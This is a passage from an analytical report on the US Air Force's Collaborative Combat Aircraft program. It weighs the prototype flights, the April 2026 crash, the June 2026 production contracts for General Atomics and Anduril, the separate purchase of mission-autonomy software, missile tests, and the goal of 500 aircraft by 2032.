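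The autopilot is part of flight autonomy, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) points out, so the accident provides little evidence about Sidekick. Alexander had defended the manual first flight by saying that General Atomics had been doing this for 33 years and knew what it was doing. The accident does weaken that argument, because the part that failed was new and much of the company's experience was with aircraft that fly gently.

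Helfrich said the response to the crash "validates our approach" of taking risks in testing so that crews face fewer of them in service. Losing an uncrewed prototype to a fault is better than having the fault appear in combat, but engineers might have been able to catch a wrong weight or balance calculation in simulation, without losing an aircraft. The public statements don't settle this. Helfrich's claim that the program had kept moving is better supported, since Air Force crews flew the YFQ-44A that same week, which was possible because the service had paid for two designs.

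### Did either method prove better?

The crash is weak evidence for Anduril's insistence on tackling its flight software first. It happened more than seven months after the YFQ-42A's manual first flight, and by then the aircraft had already made automatic takeoffs and landings. An automatic first flight might also have missed the fault, because an error in weight or balance can go unnoticed until the aircraft carries a particular load. One accident is also not enough to compare the safety of the two designs, especially without a count of the YFQ-44A's flights.

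Later tests don't distinguish between the methods either, because the two aircraft were passing different milestones on schedules that the Air Force helped to set. The General Atomics aircraft was flying with Air Force fighters by September 2026 (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). In October, an F-22 pilot controlled Anduril's aircraft from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). Hivemind then flew CCAs in formation and carried out long-range air combat tactics (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). By early December, a YFQ-42A had launched an AIM-120 from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

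General Atomics gained about two months of early flight data and still had automatic takeoffs and landings within six months. Anduril went without that early data but avoided building a ground station it didn't want, and it had nearly caught up by February. Each method seems to have suited the company that chose it. A better comparison would require knowing how much each company had to rewrite its flight software after the first flight, which neither has published.

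## How did the flights bear on the fiscal 2026 production decision?

In 2025 the Air Force planned to decide by the end of fiscal 2026 whether to put the YFQ-42A, the YFQ-44A or both into production. It chose both on 17 June 2026. The flights probably helped General Atomics and Anduril compete against three larger rivals, but didn't have to show which of the two aircraft was better. Neither aircraft was publicly known to have fired a missile by the time of the decision.

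### The plan in 2025

When the YFQ-42A first flew, neither company could count on an order. Brigadier General Jason Voorheis, then in charge of the Air Force's fighter programs, had said that the service could fund both designs but had not guaranteed either company a minimum amount of work, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

The size of the order was loosely defined too. In 2024 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, told Congress to expect "over 100 on order or delivered" in Increment 1 and an eventual fleet of 1,000 to 2,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. An aircraft "on order" might not have been built yet, so the Air Force could have met that goal with few CCAs ready to fly.

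On 31 October 2025, the day the YFQ-44A first flew, the Air Force confirmed that it still expected a production decision in fiscal 2026 despite the government shutdown. Air & Space Forces Magazine said that both aircraft should move quickly from basic handling tests to operational ones, with inert and possibly live weapon releases before the competition ended. Officials never publicly gave a more specific date. In April 2026 the deadline was still 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*.

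### The June 2026 contracts

Each company received a contract for the remaining engineering work and production. The contracts cover the first three lots, or batches. The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 CCAs from the two companies by the end of the decade, but Colonel Helfrich, the head of fighter acquisition, wouldn't say how it would divide them. He told reporters that the numbers would depend partly on how well each company delivered "capability at speed and scale," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The companies were therefore still competing for shares of the order.

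The price is classified, but Helfrich said the Air Force was meeting or beating its goal of a third of the cost of an F-35. That goal works out to about $30 million per aircraft.

The June decision settled which aircraft the Air Force wanted, but how many it could buy depended on money that Congress had not yet provided. Aviation Week reported that the service expected to award production in fiscal 2027, once lawmakers had passed that year's budget. The Air Force had asked for $996.5 million, its first request for money to buy CCAs rather than develop them. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated that this would pay for about 40 aircraft at $25 million each, although some of the money would go on spare parts.

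Helfrich said the Air Force had asked all five original bidders, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, to compete again for the new contracts rather than extending the 2024 ones. The Air Force judged them on schedule, cost and performance. He said General Atomics and Anduril won because they had shown they could meet the cost and schedule requirements.

The flights probably mattered most as support for the bids of the two companies that made them. A company that has built and flown its aircraft can back its schedule promises with its record and its cost promises with the bills for several prototypes. The other three companies had gone two years without Air Force money to build a CCA prototype for Increment 1. The Air Force hasn't published their bids, so it is unclear whether all three submitted one or how close any of them came.

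The flights mattered less in comparing the two winners, since the Air Force could buy both without ranking them. Helfrich cited no flight result in favor of either. He also said the April crash of a YFQ-42A was not a factor in the decision to award contracts to two firms. He might have meant that the crash didn't count against General Atomics, or that it wasn't the reason for keeping a second supplier. Either is plausible, since the YFQ-42A had been flying again for four weeks.

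### Was the award four months early?

The Air Force said it had awarded the aircraft contracts "four months ahead of schedule," but it didn't say which schedule. The only public deadline was the end of fiscal 2026, on 30 September 2026. The contracts were awarded on 17 June, 105 days (about three and a half months) before that deadline.

Officials may have rounded up. They may also have been working to an internal date in October, which would mean the plan had slipped slightly past the fiscal year before the service moved it up. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* lists completing the aircraft and mission autonomy selections "by the end of 2026" as a program priority, which leaves room for an October award. Fiscal 2027 money would also first have become available in October. None of this identifies the baseline, but the award beat the public deadline either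 way.

### Why the Air Force bought the software separately

On the same day, the Air Force awarded separate contracts for mission autonomy, an approach it calls "software sold separately." The A-GRA standard gives the Air Force leverage if the software performs poorly. The customer has little such leverage in a conventional program, where the company that wins the aircraft contract usually supplies the software too.

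According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the service can order software licenses for six years from a pool of six companies: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. It first funded Anduril, Collins and Shield AI for six months of development. It will then keep one or two of them for another six months, and it plans to name a primary provider by summer 2027. By then the software must be good enough for the first operational units.

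The payment terms are also unusual because the Air Force pays a supplier its full license fee only if the software gives crews a combat capability they need, and feedback from operators helps determine how much it pays. This gives suppliers a reason to keep improving the software after they have won.

In February, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* had named only Collins and Shield AI as the program's mission autonomy vendors. Anduril's Lattice, which was not then in contention for Increment 1, flew the YFQ-44A later that month, and by June the Air Force was paying Anduril to develop mission autonomy for production. The flight may have helped, because it showed that Lattice could already run on a CCA through the government standard. But the Air Force said it chose the three companies for their ability to meet its schedule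 and price requirements, and didn't mention the flight.

General Atomics, by contrast, won an aircraft contract and a place in the software pool, but no initial funding for its software. If the Air Force chooses Anduril as the primary software provider, General Atomics could end up building aircraft that run its rival's software. A-GRA is meant to make this technically possible, but the two companies would still have to cooperate.

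Buying the aircraft and software separately also reduced what the flights had to prove by June. The Air Force could choose an aircraft that flew well, carried weapons and could run outside software before it knew which software would work best in combat. The drawback is that the aircraft can't do their main job until the software is ready, and factories could be building them well before then.

### What the Air Force had seen by June

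The public record of testing divides fairly neatly around the award.

| Evidence | Date | Timing relative to the award |
|---|---|---|
| First flight of the YFQ-42A | August 2025 | Nearly ten months before |
| First flight of the YFQ-44A | 31 October 2025 | Seven and a half months before |
| Mission autonomy on both aircraft | February 2026 | About four months before |
| Carriage of inert missiles | By late February 2026 | About four months before |
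| Air Force crews operate the YFQ-44A | April 2026 | Two months before |
| YFQ-44A fires an inert missile | Announced 15 July 2026 | Four weeks after |
| F-22 pilot controls Anduril's aircraft | October 2026 | About four months after |
| YFQ-42A launches a missile from its bay | Reported 2 December 2026 | Five and a half months after |

Earlier tests had mostly shown that the aircraft could fly, accept another company's software and carry a load. The April sorties also gave some evidence about upkeep. Air Force operators, rather than engineers or test pilots, ran daily flights from preflight checks to the data download afterward, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*. That would have helped the service judge whether a small crew could operate a CCA away from the factory, at least in Anduril's case.

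The later evidence relates more directly to combat. When the Air Force signed the contracts, it had not yet publicly shown a CCA firing a missile or responding to a fighter pilot's commands. An F-22 pilot had controlled only a stand-in for a CCA.

Simulation presumably supplied much of the missing evidence. When Anduril won its contract, Mark Shushnar, its vice president for autonomous airpower, said the company had shown how the FQ-44 would perform in a high-end fight "across hundreds of hours with Air Force experts and thousands of simulations." The flights would have contributed indirectly, by letting engineers check the simulated aircraft against the real one. If the real YFQ-44A turned or accelerated less well than the simulated one, the results of the simulated battles would have been too optimistic. Neither Anduril nor the Air Force has published that comparison.

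The Air Force also had data that outsiders didn't. Its testers at Edwards were evaluating the prototypes, and Secretary Meink had said in October that the flights were providing hard data to shape requirements. The choice may therefore have been based on stronger evidence than the public record contains.

### From carrying a missile to firing one

The Air Force tested weapons in stages, starting with captive carry flights, in which inert missiles were fixed to the aircraft. A missile adds weight and drag and shifts an aircraft's balance, so these flights measured how the aircraft handled with one attached. General Ken Wilsbach, who had succeeded Allvin as chief of staff, cited the tests in February as a sign of the program's speed, DefenseScoop reported. The service was then planning live weapons tests for later in the year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

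Engineers next tested the data link between the aircraft and the missile, using simulation to check that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands exactly. After these tests, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The missile was inert, an Air Force spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, and the target was digital. The test could show that the missile left the aircraft safely and that the order to fire reached it, but not whether a CCA would hit an enemy that was turning, jamming or shooting back.

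The Air Force announced the test on 15 July without saying when it took place. It might have happened before the award, but Helfrich didn't mention it when he explained the decision.

The forecast from October 2025 was therefore only partly right. Inert missiles had flown before the competition ended, but as far as the public record shows, none had been released from an aircraft. This was partly because the Air Force moved the award forward. If it had waited until 30 September, it could have considered the YFQ-44A's launch, but not the YFQ-42A's, which was due in the fall and which Singsit reported on 2 December. The YFQ-42A's launch tested whether a missile could drop clear of the aircraft through the open doors of an internal bay, which the YFQ-44A's had not.

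In the July announcement, the Air Force also wrote that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most critical Air Force weapons programs, said that a CCA could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters."

These statements are compatible if a person approves each shot and the aircraft then handles the steps that follow, such as reaching a good firing position and preparing the missile. They are harder to reconcile if the parameters can be broad. If a pilot authorized a CCA to attack any hostile aircraft in a given area, the pilot would have made a decision, but the software would choose the target and when to fire. The Air Force didn't say how specific the parameters must be. The July test can't settle the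 question either, because a single shot at a digital target doesn't require an aircraft to choose among several real ones.

### Independent reviews

Two government bodies that regularly examine weapons programs published annual reports around the time of the decision, but neither report evaluated the CCA. The Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) checks whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) listed the CCA among 173 systems under DOT&E's oversight but had no chapter on it. The report covers the year to 30 September 2025, and only the YFQ-42A had flown by then, so there was little to assess.

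The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) on 2 July, two weeks after the award. The report covers 104 costly programs and has individual entries for many of them, including an upgrade to the F-22's sensors, but none for the CCA.

DOT&E's fiscal 2025 findings on other programs suggest that a production contract is weak evidence that a weapon will pass an independent combat test. DOT&E judged the combat effectiveness of 11 systems and found only four fully effective. It found three of 13 suitable for use in the field, with unreliable hardware and software among the common problems. These were different weapons at different stages, so the figures don't predict how the CCA will do.

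GAO's main complaint was that programs meant to move quickly often begin with immature technology, as did 18 of the 40 that entered one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes between 2018 and 2025. GAO recommended that such programs either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. The Air Force's approach to the CCA resembles the second option, though GAO didn't make that comparison. The Air Force is buying the aircraft while three companies continue to work on the mission software. This approach depends on the software being ready before many aircraft are finished.

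### Production and the plan for 500 aircraft

Both companies started building before they won the award. Anduril completed its first Ohio-built Fury on 27 July, after 126 days of work at Arsenal-1, its factory southeast of Columbus (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*), so work began around 23 March, about 12 weeks before the award. General Atomics' president, David Alexander, said on the day of the award that manufacturing was "already well underway." Starting early was a risk, but it made the companies' delivery schedules more credible.

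Testing continued alongside production. By the end of July, Air Force units were using both prototypes at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to work out weapons loading, maintenance and operating procedures. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* describes a multi-day exercise at the base that also tested distributed operations, in which a force spreads its aircraft and crews across several sites.

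White said in March 2026 that Air Force planners were reviewing Kendall's figures for how many aircraft to buy and might expand Increment 1, partly to avoid a gap in production before Increment 2. He also said the service was "finding a greater operational use" for the aircraft, including work that crewed aircraft now do. Experience with the prototypes may therefore have influenced the size of the fleet more than the choice of supplier, although White didn't credit any particular flight.

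On 14 September, Meink announced a new target, saying the Air Force intended to have at least 500 CCAs in service by 2032. He also announced the production aircraft's official names, the FQ-42A Vengeance and FQ-44A Fury, and said that both were coming off their production lines, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Trevithick (2026) noted in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that the target was higher than the service's recent plans. It was also a stricter measure than Kendall's, because aircraft on order don't count as in service.

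Meink's target is easy to confuse with two others. In June the Air Force repeated its long-term aim of about 1,000 CCAs but gave no date. Aviation Week's *USAF Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft* (2026) reports a goal of 1,000 new autonomous aircraft by 2032, but half of those would be Massed Modular Aircraft, a different drone due to replace the Reaper.

Reaching 500 would take much faster production than the Air Force had budgeted for. If it had only 150 CCAs at the end of 2030, it would need about 175 more in each of the next two years, over four times the 40 or so that the fiscal 2027 request might buy. Anduril designed its Ohio line to build up to 150 a year, so that line alone couldn't supply 175. General Atomics has since enlisted Spirit Defense to help it build the FQ-42A faster, according to *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*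 (Trevithick, 2026). Spirit is a subsidiary of Boeing, one of the three companies that the Air Force had turned down in June.
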